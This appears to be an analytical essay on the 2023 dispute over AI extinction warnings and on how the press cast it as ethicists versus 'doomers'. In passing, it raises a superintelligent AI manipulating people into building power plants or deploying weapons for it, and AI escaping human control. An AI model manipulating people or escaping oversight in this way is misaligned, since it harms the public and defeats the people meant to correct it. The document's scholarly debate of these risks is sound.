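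Price and Connelly acknowledge several differences between that launch and AI. Boisjoly's group had designed the system whose failure they predicted, while nobody has yet built the kind of AI that most worries the signatories. NASA had procedures for assessing the engineers' advice, though those procedures failed, and AI had no equivalent. Price and Connelly think this gap places more responsibility on institutions like *Nature*. They consider the number of lives at stake the most important difference, with seven at risk in the launch and eight billion from AI.

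The comparison has other weaknesses that they do not discuss. The engineers' warning is famous because it came true, and using it as the example leaves out the warnings that came to nothing. The engineers also wanted something specific and fairly modest, a delay until the weather was warmer. The extinction statement calls for no particular action, and *Nature*'s editors had no launch to stop. They objected to how much of the public discussion extinction was taking up. An editor could agree that extinction from AI is too serious to ignore and still believe that it was getting too much attention in June 2023, although the editorial's headline does not fit that view.

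The interests involved also differ from those in the Challenger case. In 1986 the engineers wanted to wait and the managers wanted to launch, whereas in 2023 some of the people giving the warning were themselves managers. Price and Connelly advise decision makers to ignore attacks on whistleblowers' motives unless those attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. Attacks on the motives of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei arguably do, but they do not discredit Hinton or Bengio.

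Price and Connelly then consider how small the risk would have to be. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the true figure nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation, with about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, has roughly one accident for every 10 million flights. They propose this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. But it is a risk per flight, and the world still has about three accidents every year. A limit for extinction has to cover a definite period or number of systems, which they do not specify.

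In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price answers two further objections. One is that the engineers had evidence for their probabilities and people worried about AI do not. He replies that this is a matter of degree, since nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either, and that people often have to rely on experts' rough judgements when they cannot avoid a decision. This is reasonable, although Boisjoly's group did have data about the danger. The other objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count when the disaster is big enough, anyone could block anything by imagining a sufficiently terrible outcome. Price replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but he relies on a 2021 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is not a neutral source for what the field as a whole believes.

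In October, *Nature* printed a letter from the two men titled *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*. The phrase "as well" makes this a much milder request than the demand in their July text that the journal reconsider.

### The word "priority"

Several critics of the statement focused on its claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They had a stronger basis for objecting than critics of the pause letter did, because calling something a priority implies that it should come ahead of other things. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published their response, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, on the day the statement appeared. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Jeremy Howard works at fast.ai, the AI education group that published the piece on its website. Arvind Narayanan had co-written the AI Snake Oil newsletter's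 criticism of the pause letter.

They argue that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the signatories think existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they say, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories think the danger is further off and depends on an unpredictable scientific advance, then risks that are already here should come first. This leaves out an obvious third position. Someone might expect the danger in ten years and believe that preparing for it will take ten years, which would make the work urgent now.

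Lazar and colleagues are more persuasive about power. They think the greatest risks have historically come from people who used technology to gain wealth and control, and the executives who signed the statement were very well placed to do the same. Rules designed for rogue AI could strengthen their position further. A "rogue human" with an AI system could also do most of the harm that people fear from a rogue machine, and much sooner. Their case does not depend on extinction being impossible, and they allow that recent advances may have made it more likely. They want extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it. They also go further than the extinction statement by asking whether a democratic majority anywhere wants anyone to build "god-like AI" at all.

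In an opinion piece for the science magazine Undark, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, responded to the objection that people can attend to both extinction risk and AI's current harms. In theory they can, he writes, but in practice "money and attention are finite", and he thinks the word "priority" in the statement is an acknowledgment of this. It is only a partial one, because the statement compares extinction with pandemics and nuclear war and does not rank it against biased software or surveillance.

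Calo also explains why companies might prefer to talk about extinction. Fixing bias, job losses and environmental damage requires staff and spending that shareholders dislike, and investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off members of their privacy, security and ethics teams. He expects that a company could respond to the risk of extinction with vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. The warning also advertises the product, because a technology that might end humanity sounds like one every business needs. Calo says he knows many of the signatories and believes most are sincere, so his argument does not require a plot. However, it assumes that governments would accept white papers as an adequate response, when a government that took extinction seriously could demand something much more expensive, such as a halt to training.

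Nuria Oliver and six other board members of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, made the case more gently in *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks rather than speculating about its potential*, published in The Conversation on 21 June. They said it was not their place to tell anyone not to worry about "the more exotic risks". But they thought that focusing on existential risk drew attention away from documented problems and caused needless panic. They listed ten challenges that should come first, including manipulation, discrimination, invasion of privacy, the low pay of workers who label data, the carbon footprint of large models and the concentration of power in a few companies. They called for regulation to address them.

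Oliver and colleagues put the danger from superintelligence in context by comparing it with the 3.6 billion people who are highly vulnerable to climate change, the roughly one billion who live on less than a dollar a day and the two billion affected by conflict. These figures don't help the argument much, because most of the ten AI challenges would also look like distractions when compared with the extreme poverty of a billion people.

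### Improbable, and stoppable on the way

The most thorough of that summer's distraction op-eds was *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, published in the magazine *Noema*. It argues that a superintelligent machine is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction and that people would have many chances to prevent it. People who worked at the same institution sometimes took different sides in the debate. Three of the four writers belonged to Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio also worked, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, where several executives had signed the statement.

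They begin with how one species can cause the extinction of another. It can compete for the same resources, hunt or over-consume the other species, or alter the environment that species needs. Greater intelligence does not decide the outcome. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

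They argue that AI cannot do any of these things by itself. People supply its electricity, chips and networks, and to survive without people it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and factories. It cannot hunt anyone unless someone gives it control of weapons. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build and how they power them. Each step towards a dangerous machine would therefore give people a chance to see the risk growing and intervene.

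This is a much better argument than calling extinction science fiction, because it identifies conditions that people can watch for. It also assumes that people would recognise a checkpoint and agree to stop there. Swoboda and colleagues note that the pause letter in effect proposed stopping at one, and six months later the companies had not stopped. Richards and colleagues consider whether a machine might persuade people to build power plants or deploy weapons for it. They propose tackling the scams and manipulation that exist today, much as organisations train people to recognise phishing emails. That would be worth doing anyway, but it would protect against a superintelligent manipulator only if the manipulator's methods resembled those of today's scammers.

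They then discuss Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the loss from being wrong is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so preventing extinction would always take priority. They reject this reasoning, pointing out that societies spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids because a large impact is improbable and other problems are more pressing. The comparison would be more useful if they could put a number on the AI risk, as astronomers can for asteroids. Price and Connelly do not rely on infinite losses, and their proposed limit shows how far apart the two sides were. A chance of one in a million is extremely small by ordinary standards but still ten times higher than one in 10 million.

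Richards and colleagues give the most detailed account of how attention to one risk might reduce attention to others. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what matters, so public discussion tends to settle on one thing at a time. They also describe how policies aimed at existential risk could make other problems worse. Restricting the open release of models might help prevent an uncontrollable AI, but it could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Requiring researchers to answer questions about existential risk might leave them less time to check whether their results are reproducible or their models biased. Like Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier point about secrecy, these examples don't depend on attention being zero-sum.

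Their claim about attention is less convincing. They say that prioritising existential risk could weaken efforts against known harms, but that "the converse is not true". But if attention is finite, time spent on biased software also takes time away from superintelligence. The asymmetry holds only if work on present harms reduces future risk more than work on future risk reduces present harms. They do believe that addressing today's problems may prevent extinction, but they also say that research on manipulative behaviour in AI would bring immediate benefits, and that discussing rogue superintelligence could draw policymakers' attention to AI safety. The second concession is close to what Häggström later said in defence of the warnings.

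Their recommendations are more moderate than their title. They want some research on existential risk to continue and object only to making it a global priority. They also regret the growing hostility between AI ethics and AI safety. They note that leaders in AI ethics had signed neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement, and that many in the field seemed to dismiss AI progress altogether.

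Bender and Alex Hanna, the director of research at DAIR, took a much harder line in *Scientific American* on 12 August. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Bender and Hanna, 2023) opens with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They call these the real threat from AI, as opposed to its "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". They add discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages.

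In the version that Scientific American printed in February 2024, under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction", Bender and Hanna explain how they think the distraction works. They say AI companies publish reports that look like science and "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and people worried about extinction then cite them. One example is a 155-page Microsoft paper that claims to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Another is OpenAI's claim that its systems can solve problems absent from their training data, which outsiders could not test because the company would not describe the data. The criticism of secrecy is sound, and regulators had good reason to want independent evidence, but an untested claim may still be true. Bender and Hanna also repeat the Stochastic Parrots view that language models understand nothing, add that the models cannot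 reason, and treat both claims as settled.

### Critics who feared regulation

The critics disagreed about how the warnings would affect regulation. *Nature*'s editors feared that the warnings would weaken the case for it, while Lazar and colleagues expected them to lead to rules that suited the companies. Both could be right, because a company may welcome licences that keep out competitors but resist limits on its own products. Altman had expressed support for licensing the makers of the most advanced models and, according to Calo, had also warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if the rules there became too burdensome.

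Bennett, a researcher on artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level abilities, developed the point about licences in The Conversation the day after news of the statement broke. He wrote that competitors could copy most of what went into ChatGPT. According to a memo apparently leaked from Google, neither it nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting defence against rivals, and Bennett argued that licences could provide one. He also doubted the danger itself, because ChatGPT's underlying models needed huge amounts of data to learn what people grasp from a few examples. He thought it implausible that enough intelligence would bring unlimited power, since otherwise "more scientists would be billionaires". He worried that hurried regulation would stifle small companies and open-source projects, but did not argue that fear of extinction takes attention from present harms.

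Vijay Pande, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, attacked the warnings because he wanted less regulation. In *A.I. fear-mongering won't make the world a better place* (Fortune, 13 June), Pande (2023) compares AI to electricity and cars and predicts that it will give ordinary people access to services now reserved for the rich. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but describes many fears about it as new versions of old problems, such as scams, and says they should not be used to "bring down the regulatory hammer". Like *Nature*'s editors, he complains of fearmongering, but he does not want governments to focus on present harms instead. He thinks society will deal with those too as it adapts.

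Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, is harder to classify. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to his readers the week after the statement, he wrote that he could not see how AI would lead to extinction and that its overall effect was hugely beneficial. He then recommended several other critics, including Bender and the investor Marc Andreessen, who both thought extinction was the wrong thing to worry about but agreed about very little else. Bender called talk of doom a distraction from discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour, while Andreessen regarded the fears as another moral panic about new technology.

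Ng made one version of the distraction argument himself. He suggested that regulators who spend time preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own are not spending it on privacy, transparency or antitrust rules, which would be less convenient for technology companies. He thought a rule against autonomous launches was unnecessary because no nuclear power had publicly considered such a system. Richards and colleagues, in contrast, cited a ban on autonomous AI in the nuclear chain of command as an example of a measure everyone could probably support. Ng also felt obliged to keep an open mind, partly out of respect for Hinton and Bengio, and promised to speak to people who believed in the risk and report what he learned.

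The table lists the pieces roughly in order of publication and shows which argue that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms.

| Author | Outlet | Date in 2023 | Main claim | Distraction argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazar and colleagues | fast.ai | 30 May | The people who control AI are a more urgent danger than rogue machines | Yes, in a moderate form |
| Bennett | The Conversation | About 31 May | Extinction is implausible and fear of it helps established companies | No |
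| Ng | Letter to readers | Early June | AI has no clear route to causing extinction | In part |
| Pande | Fortune | 13 June | Fear should not lead to heavy regulation | No |
| Oliver and colleagues | The Conversation | 21 June | Ten existing problems should come first | Yes |
| *Nature*'s editors | *Nature* | Late June | Doomsday talk feeds a race and lets executives dominate the debate | Yes |
| Richards and colleagues | *Noema* | Summer | Extinction is very unlikely, preventable and not a global priority | Yes, at the greatest length |
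| Calo | Undark | Summer | Warning of extinction is cheaper for companies than repairing present harms | Yes |
| Bender and Hanna | *Scientific American* | 12 August | Existing harms are the real threat and extinction is hype | Yes |

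## How reporters turned the argument into two camps

The critics of 2023 disagreed about regulation, whether AI could cause extinction at all, and which harms had already occurred. Several of the best-known news reports gave a simpler account, in which people worried about AI were either ethicists concerned with the present or "doomers" concerned with extinction.

One explanation is that reporters turned an argument about priorities into a story about two camps. They presented the argument as a rebuttal, named each side, kept going back to the same few people to speak for it, and later used the names to explain other events. The coverage contains examples of all of this. But the names were in use before the rebuttal, and many of the most hostile words came from the participants themselves.

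### Two factions before ChatGPT

Piper (2022) described the division in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, published by the news site Vox on 10 August 2022, more than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The factions were "deeply divided", according to the rest of her headline. She called one AI ethics and the other AI alignment, after the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Her example of an ethics problem was a system that learns from biased data and refuses women the credit card limits it would give equally qualified men. The alignment problem she described was that methods of overseeing and training AI might work less and less well as systems grew more powerful, until people had handed the future to machines whose goals they did not understand.

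A few lines into the article, Piper adds that ethicists and alignment researchers often work on similar problems, which readers who saw only the headline would have missed. The headline had some basis, though, because she also reported that researchers on social harms had struggled to attract attention and money. Bristow and colleagues cite her on this grievance.

Piper's article came out in August 2022, seven months before the pause letter. Bristow and colleagues misdate it to August 2023 and list it with the coverage that had made the tensions more visible over the previous eighteen months, or since about March 2023. Reporters who covered the letter did not need to invent two factions, because Piper had already described them to a general audience, and Seth Baum had done so for readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2016.

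### The week of the pause letter

On 31 March 2023, three days after the letter became public, Reuters ran the headline "AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research". The headline makes a limited objection sound widespread, though the report itself names no camps. Of the four experts who objected, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had written one paper together, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen had co-written another. Those two papers were among the twelve works the letter cited. Dan Hendrycks, who stood by the letter, told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating.

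Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, a practical objection that someone who feared extinction and wanted an enforceable pause could also have made. The report uses both remarks as evidence of the same rejection.

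Reuters did not mention the letter's proposals for regulators, audits, liability and watermarking. It also left out the reply that DAIR published the same day, possibly because it came too late for the reporter to include. Readers learned that experts had disowned the campaign, but not that some of those experts supported some of its proposals.

Devin Coldewey covered the reply for TechCrunch under the headline "Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter they say 'ignores the actual harms'". "Ethicists" was a reasonable word for Mitchell and Gebru, who had led a team called Ethical AI, but Gebru is also a computer scientist, and Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major are linguists. Part of their objection was technical, since they denied that language models had the "human-competitive intelligence" the letter ascribed to them. Calling them ethicists may lead readers to assume that they disagreed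 with the letter's signatories only about values, when they also disagreed about what the models can do.

Other headlines that week used similar verbs. The *Guardian* wrote that the letter "sparks controversy". PC Gamer's full headline, which began *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, added that researchers cited in the letter had "blasted" it. Yet the PC Gamer article reports that Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of the letter's measures, and quotes their demand that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and "preventing exploitative labor practices". Computer games sites rarely discuss the working conditions of data labellers, but this one did because a letter signed by Elon Musk had made the critics newsworthy. This is slight evidence that attention is not always zero-sum.

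It was fair to report DAIR's text as a rebuttal and to lead with the conflict, because DAIR mentions the points of agreement only briefly and spends most of its reply criticizing the letter. But calling it a rebuttal leaves out that DAIR also asked for rules that many of the letter's signatories would have accepted.

Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* went further in sorting people into sides. Its headline used the word "doom", which does not appear in the letter. The article quoted Gebru, who likened longtermism to a cult, and then Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, who complained that the moratorium contained "no literal proposals". He was wrong, since the letter lists quite a few. The article grouped the two together because both disliked the letter, even though Gebru wanted companies like Levie's to face stricter rules.

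Popular Science also turned to Bender, and to Émile Torres, whom it introduced as a philosopher and historian focused on existential risk. Torres said that longtermists had promoted artificial general intelligence as "this messianic thing", that billionaires and companies had then started building it, and that the same people were now "freaking out" about the pace. This charge makes the people giving the warning partly responsible for the danger. The camp names are a poor guide to what someone studies, since Torres works on existential risk and is one of the harshest critics of the people most worried about it. The article also told readers that some of the letter's supporters believed researchers were close to creating sentient machines like those in *The Matrix*, though the letter doesn't mention sentience.

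Within days, Gebru, Bender and Mitchell had become the usual voices of one side, while Max Tegmark and Hendrycks spoke for the other in the Reuters report. Reporters had good reason to call the critics at first, because the letter had cited their paper. Quoting them becomes a distortion only when later articles use them to represent everyone who works on AI's social harms.

Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), published the same day as the Reuters report, described several groups with different and sometimes competing aims rather than two camps. It called Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written in *Time* that AI's dangers might require an airstrike on a rogue data centre, an "AI safety evangelist". It also noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed the pause letter. These leaders wanted neither a pause nor the rules DAIR proposed, so they did not obviously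 fit into a story about ethicists and doomers, though they had more influence over what happened next than anyone who signed.

ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, another guide to the "rival factions", included a heading on each one's influence. Some members of one faction worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and a close network of organisations produced research that spread its views. One example was a 2022 survey in which the group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that human inability to control AI could end humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent. The guide pointed out that AI Impacts had received support from four organisations with ties to effective altruism, including the Future of Life Institute. Readers should know who paid for a survey, but the funding does not tell them whether its questions were fair or who chose to answer, and it is easy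 to stop asking about these things once the survey is treated as one faction's evidence.

### From the extinction statement to September

Columbia Journalism Review discussed the extinction statement a week after its release and said that hoping AI will improve people's lives is compatible with fearing very bad outcomes. It also repeated Bender's "Look a monster!" tweet from Sara Goudarzi's article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so both publications relied on the same tweet for the critics' view.

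An interview in the same article shows how a journalist's questions can assign someone to a side. Mike Laws of the *Review* suggested to John Mecklin, the *Bulletin*'s editor in chief, that Goudarzi had sounded sceptical of the statement, and asked how she could criticise people for raising the alarm about their own invention when veterans of the atomic bomb project had founded the *Bulletin*. Mecklin did not accept the premise, saying Goudarzi had merely noted that AI was already causing problems and that some observers suspected the warnings were a distraction. He added that his contributors had always held conflicting views, and that the *Bulletin*'s chief executive had just co-written a *Newsweek* piece calling AI the nuclear bomb of the 21st century. Mecklin thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to manage a broad range of AI technologies.

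Mecklin had earlier made the distraction argument in reverse. In 2022 he told a climate-journalism group that if people did not attend to existential issues first, there would be no civilisation left in which other issues could matter. Articles do compete for limited space in a magazine. But in 2020 Mecklin estimated that nuclear weapons and climate change each made up about 40 per cent of the *Bulletin*'s coverage, so an extra article about rogue AI could displace one about missiles as easily as one about biased software.

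Ryan-Mosley (2023) named no camps in her newsletter for MIT Technology Review, but she took the critics' side in its headline, *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, which implied that the other risks were not real. The newsletter came out on 9 June, ten days after the extinction statement. Ryan-Mosley had been following sessions at RightsCon in Costa Rica, the world's largest digital rights conference, where ethicists, activists and policymakers were all talking about the rush to release large language models. The choice of event largely determined whose concerns she would hear. People go to a digital rights conference because they work on matters such as surveillance and censorship, and few of them would have had a professional reason to discuss superintelligence.

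On 5 July the *Washington Post* published Nitasha Tiku's report "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". The line under the headline described a "billionaire-backed movement" that was recruiting students to fight killer AI. Tiku discussed effective altruism and spoke to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded student groups. According to Bristow and colleagues, who cite her report for both points, critics complained that the movement had been better at recruiting on campuses and had managed to "hijack" the conversation. This version of the distraction argument is more concrete than the one in most of the op-eds, because a reporter can find out who paid for a student fellowship but can't directly check whether public attention was diverted. The word "fixated", though, implies that the students were wrong to worry.

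Lorena O'Neil's August article for *Rolling Stone* focused on the critics. Rolling Stone India's edition, *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), opens with Gebru, who grew up in Ethiopia and studied electrical engineering at Stanford before moving into AI. At academic conferences she would see only four or five Black people. O'Neil reported the researchers' professional setbacks and how others had dismissed their concerns as less existentially serious than the fear of losing control. She also included the phrase "spicy autocorrect" for large language models, which Bristow and colleagues give as an example of what irritates the safety side. The headline doesn't mention extinction and uses "warn" for the women's concerns about AI's social harms and "us" for the people who ignored them.

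By September, reporters were covering the disagreement itself. In the *Wall Street Journal*, Sam Schechner and Deepa Seetharaman asked how worried people should be about AI's threat to humanity, and the headline included the line "Even Tech Leaders Can't Agree". That line refers to disagreement among people who build the technology and leaves out ethicists. The article also included objections. Bristow and colleagues cite it for safety researchers' complaint that they too faced social and professional punishment for speaking up, and list it among the works that asked for more nuance.

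An essay that same month, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), was as combative as any two-camp article but described three factions. Two of them were people worried about "far-future risks that sound like science fiction" and people alarmed by today's chatbots and deepfakes. The essay also made the broad claim that these divisions lay beneath almost all the testimony, manifestos and public declarations about AI.

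### How the names spread

In 2022 Piper had given both sides the names of research fields. The ethicists kept theirs, but the other side gradually came to be called "doomers." An *Atlantic* article in June 2023 called "AI doomerism" a decoy, and in September *Politico* put "Silicon Valley doomers" in a headline about the British prime minister's plans for AI. The labels are unequal, since "ethicist" is a job title and "doomer" is close to an insult. Using "ethics" for only one side is also misleading because, as Bristow and colleagues point out, longtermism and effective altruism are themselves views in moral philosophy.

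Reporters also applied the names to events that had little to do with the original dispute. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. Prospect described the affair as an apparent debate between two schools, the "doomers" on the board, who feared that advanced AI might decide to eliminate humanity, and the "accelerationists" who opposed them. In its public statement, the board had said only that Altman was not consistently candid with it. Fear of extinction may have influenced some board members, but the existing labels made that explanation look more certain than it was.

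By the end of 2023, reporters were describing a debate between two sides that both took extremely powerful AI for granted. This left out the ethicists who had spent the year arguing that extinction was the wrong thing to talk about. It probably hurt them more than the earlier two-camp story, which had at least given them half the space.

The following March, Sharon Goldman of VentureBeat reported a staff revolt at NIST, the American standards agency, over the expected appointment of an "effective altruist" AI researcher. Employees may have objected because they thought the movement's ideas would bias the agency's work. But readers can't tell from the label what the researcher had done or proposed.

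The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was still using the label "doomer" in April 2026, when it reported that AI safety groups were recruiting science educators and other online creators. It wrote that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That can be true even if the researchers in the 2022 survey believed their 10 per cent estimate, because a danger can be serious without being imminent. Some of the safety groups wanted an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, while others wanted people to realise that time to act might be running out.

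### People who fit neither camp

Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, signed the extinction statement and regretted it within two days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a blog post of 1 June, Schneier (2023) wrote that people should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robots because these systems affect the physical world directly and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which an attacker who finds one flaw can break every system of the same kind. His concern did not depend on superintelligence. He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. A reporter who counted signatures would have put him with the doomers, but his fear of ordinary attackers and badly secured machines is closer to the present harms that critics wanted people to discuss.

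Dori-Hacohen, who thinks today's AI can worsen existential threats, fits neither camp. She told Reuters it was "pretty rich" of Musk to sign a letter warning of propaganda, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it. Twitter was about to charge researchers for data, and she said this had already hurt her laboratory's work on misinformation. Her complaint is about a present harm, and its target is a man the coverage treated as a leading voice of the other camp.

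Richards and colleagues, who also called extinction warnings a distraction, would also be hard to place in either camp. One of them was a Google vice president, but in the usual story, critics of extinction talk stand outside the large companies and accuse those inside of changing the subject. Bristow and colleagues give two more examples: the economist Tyler Cowen, who criticised the extinction statement in a Bloomberg column, and the investor Marc Andreessen. They say neither man's combination of views matches the stereotype of an ethicist or an alignment researcher.

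People differ on some questions that have little to do with extinction. Bristow and colleagues list nine, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether the AI companies' power is antidemocratic, and whether openly released models will be a significant danger. If each question had only a yes or no answer, there would be 512 combinations of answers, and the two-camp story describes two of them. That count slightly overstates the problem, because the answers tend to go together. Someone who expects AI to do most jobs soon, for example, is probably more likely to worry about losing control of it. Bristow and colleagues accept that views may correlate with the divide, and if the correlation were strong enough, two camps would be a rough but usable summary.

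The two-camp account also leaves out open-source developers, security professionals, regulators and people outside the rich countries, all of whom have interests in AI that neither camp represents. The division does not follow political lines either, since the left and the right each include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not.

### Bender's objection to the "schism"

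In July 2023, after journalists asked her about a "schism" between the two groups, Bender published a blog post called "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". A schism is a split within a single body, such as a church, so the word implies that people worried about AI had once worked together and then fallen out.

The history supports her view. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. They trace AI safety to mid-20th-century problems in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course, and to a later community that formed around existential risk. In many cases, the two groups had never really interacted. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins around 1995 with the Extropians, an online mailing list for people who hoped technology would transform humanity. A teenage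 Yudkowsky became a prominent voice there, and other members included Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Some of the people who would warn about superintelligence and some who would try to build it thus came from the same small forum, so if there was a schism, it is better placed between them than between ethics and safety.

But Bender's objection counts more against the word "schism" than against the picture of two camps. Piper had written of factions, and Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of camps, and neither word implies that the two groups were once united. Separate origins also make the groups more likely to have different habits and to misunderstand each other.

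Bender wasn't asking reporters to play down the disagreement either. According to Bristow and colleagues, she traced the safety side's concerns to eugenics in the same post and found nothing of value in them. She also wrote that the elites who focused on extinction were unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". That might explain why a wealthy person would overlook a biased benefits system, but not why Yoshua Bengio, who wanted harm to people alive today taken seriously, also feared losing control of AI. It also has no bearing on how likely that loss of control is.

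Her complaint is therefore almost the opposite of the one made by Bristow and colleagues, who want reporters to stop exaggerating a quarrel between groups with much in common. She objects to treating the groups as two halves of one field, because this gives people she considers badly wrong an equal claim to be heard. She might dislike even a balanced article that satisfied Bristow and colleagues.

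### Did the press overstate the conflict?

Bristow and colleagues write that both traditional and social media overstate the extent of the conflict, and that the stereotypes could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Their only source for this is a tweet by Mitchell from early June 2023. She is credible in one respect, because reporters had been quoting her as a representative of one camp and she had little to gain from saying that the camps were closer than they looked, but this is still one participant's opinion. She also posted the tweet before the articles by Tiku, O'Neil, and Schechner and Seetharaman came out, so she cannot have been judging them.

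Bristow and colleagues show in detail that the stereotypes of the two groups are inaccurate, but they do not establish that the press overstated the conflict. That would require measuring how hostile the groups were and comparing it with how hostile the coverage made them seem, and they do neither. A newspaper could describe two groups badly and still be right that many of their members disliked each other.

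There is a good deal of evidence that the two camps really were hostile to each other. Scott Aaronson had remarked on their mutual contempt months before the pause letter, and Häggström largely agreed with him. Gebru herself used the word "cult", and Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Bristow and colleagues describe people on the safety side gloating about the media attention their ideas had received, and some on the ethics side rejecting the idea of building bridges. They believe the second group is a minority, but they withhold the references, along with several others, because the subject is so sensitive. For the same reason, they decided not to name anyone who had commented on their draft. These precautions suggest that the hostility did not exist mainly in the newspapers.

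The disagreement also has causes that different headlines would not remove. Bristow and colleagues themselves trace it partly to differing views on how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect this to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethicists generally consider the likelihood negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in their values. Safety research aims to protect the greatest number of people, including later generations, while ethics research gives priority to those who already bear most of the burdens.

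Reporters mostly described hostility that already existed, but some also treated people who had made one criticism or signed one letter as belonging to a side. Headlines tended to leave out the areas of agreement, although PC Gamer and Piper both mentioned them in the text. Bristow and colleagues list many of these areas. Both groups think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, both want regulation and support many of the same proposals, and both worry that design flaws will be harder to fix later.

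The prediction that the story of two camps could make itself true is plausible. A researcher who worries about both biased software and loss of control reads that there are two camps, assumes that nobody else shares both worries, and keeps quiet about one of them. The camps then look more uniform, which seems to confirm the next article about them. In support, Bristow and colleagues cite studies of political conflict that found societies are more stable when people's loyalties cut across one another than when they line up. Much of that research concerns civil war and party politics. It is an open question whether a few newspaper articles can have a similar effect on a research field, and Bristow and colleagues do not test it.

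They also argue that the press had a commercial reason to favour talk of extinction, because it is dramatic and people tend to think pessimists are intelligent. Techdirt's *2023*, a review of what it calls "the year of AI panic", describes the coverage as a "headline competition" that peaked with *Time*'s June cover, "The End of Humanity". An early success was a *New York Times* account of a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that software companies normally just fix such a bug and apologise, but that this one had become one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. These incentives explain alarming headlines better than they explain the two-camp story, because an editor who only wanted to frighten readers would have had no reason to include the ethicists.

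Neither Bristow and colleagues nor Techdirt counted how many articles divided people into two camps. A count would need a sample chosen without regard to headlines, and a record of how many sides each article named, whom it quoted and whether it mentioned any agreement. The prominent articles of 2022 and 2023 are not such a sample, because people remember and cite them partly for the conflict they describe. Even these few articles did not all describe two camps. Reuters and Ryan-Mosley named none, Semafor found several, and the essay on Schneier's site counted three.

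## The replies, and whether the argument holds

Even if reporters exaggerated the hostility between ethicists and doomers, the critics could still have been right that warnings of extinction drew attention away from present harms. The best-known objection to that claim predates the pause letter. In 2021, the day after his hostile reply to Daron Acemoglu's *Washington Post* op-ed, the blogger Scott Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*

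### When one worry displaces another

Some readers had offered Alexander a better version of Acemoglu's argument, in which the public has limited interest in AI, so attention to superintelligence leaves less for unemployment or autonomous weapons. Alexander agreed that this could make sense, but he wondered why, if every cause competes with every other, people so rarely say so about anything except AI.

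Alexander invented six arguments of the same form to show how odd they sound. One is that people should worry about the police faking evidence instead of police brutality. Another is that they should worry about the civil war then under way in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war, and a third is that they should worry about people dying of pneumonia instead of preparing for pandemics. Alexander thought the police example sounds wrong because the two abuses are so similar that publicising one makes the public readier to believe in the other. Very different topics don't interfere with each other either. Obstruction in Congress and new COVID variants in poor countries compete for newspaper columns in theory, but nobody treats them as rivals.

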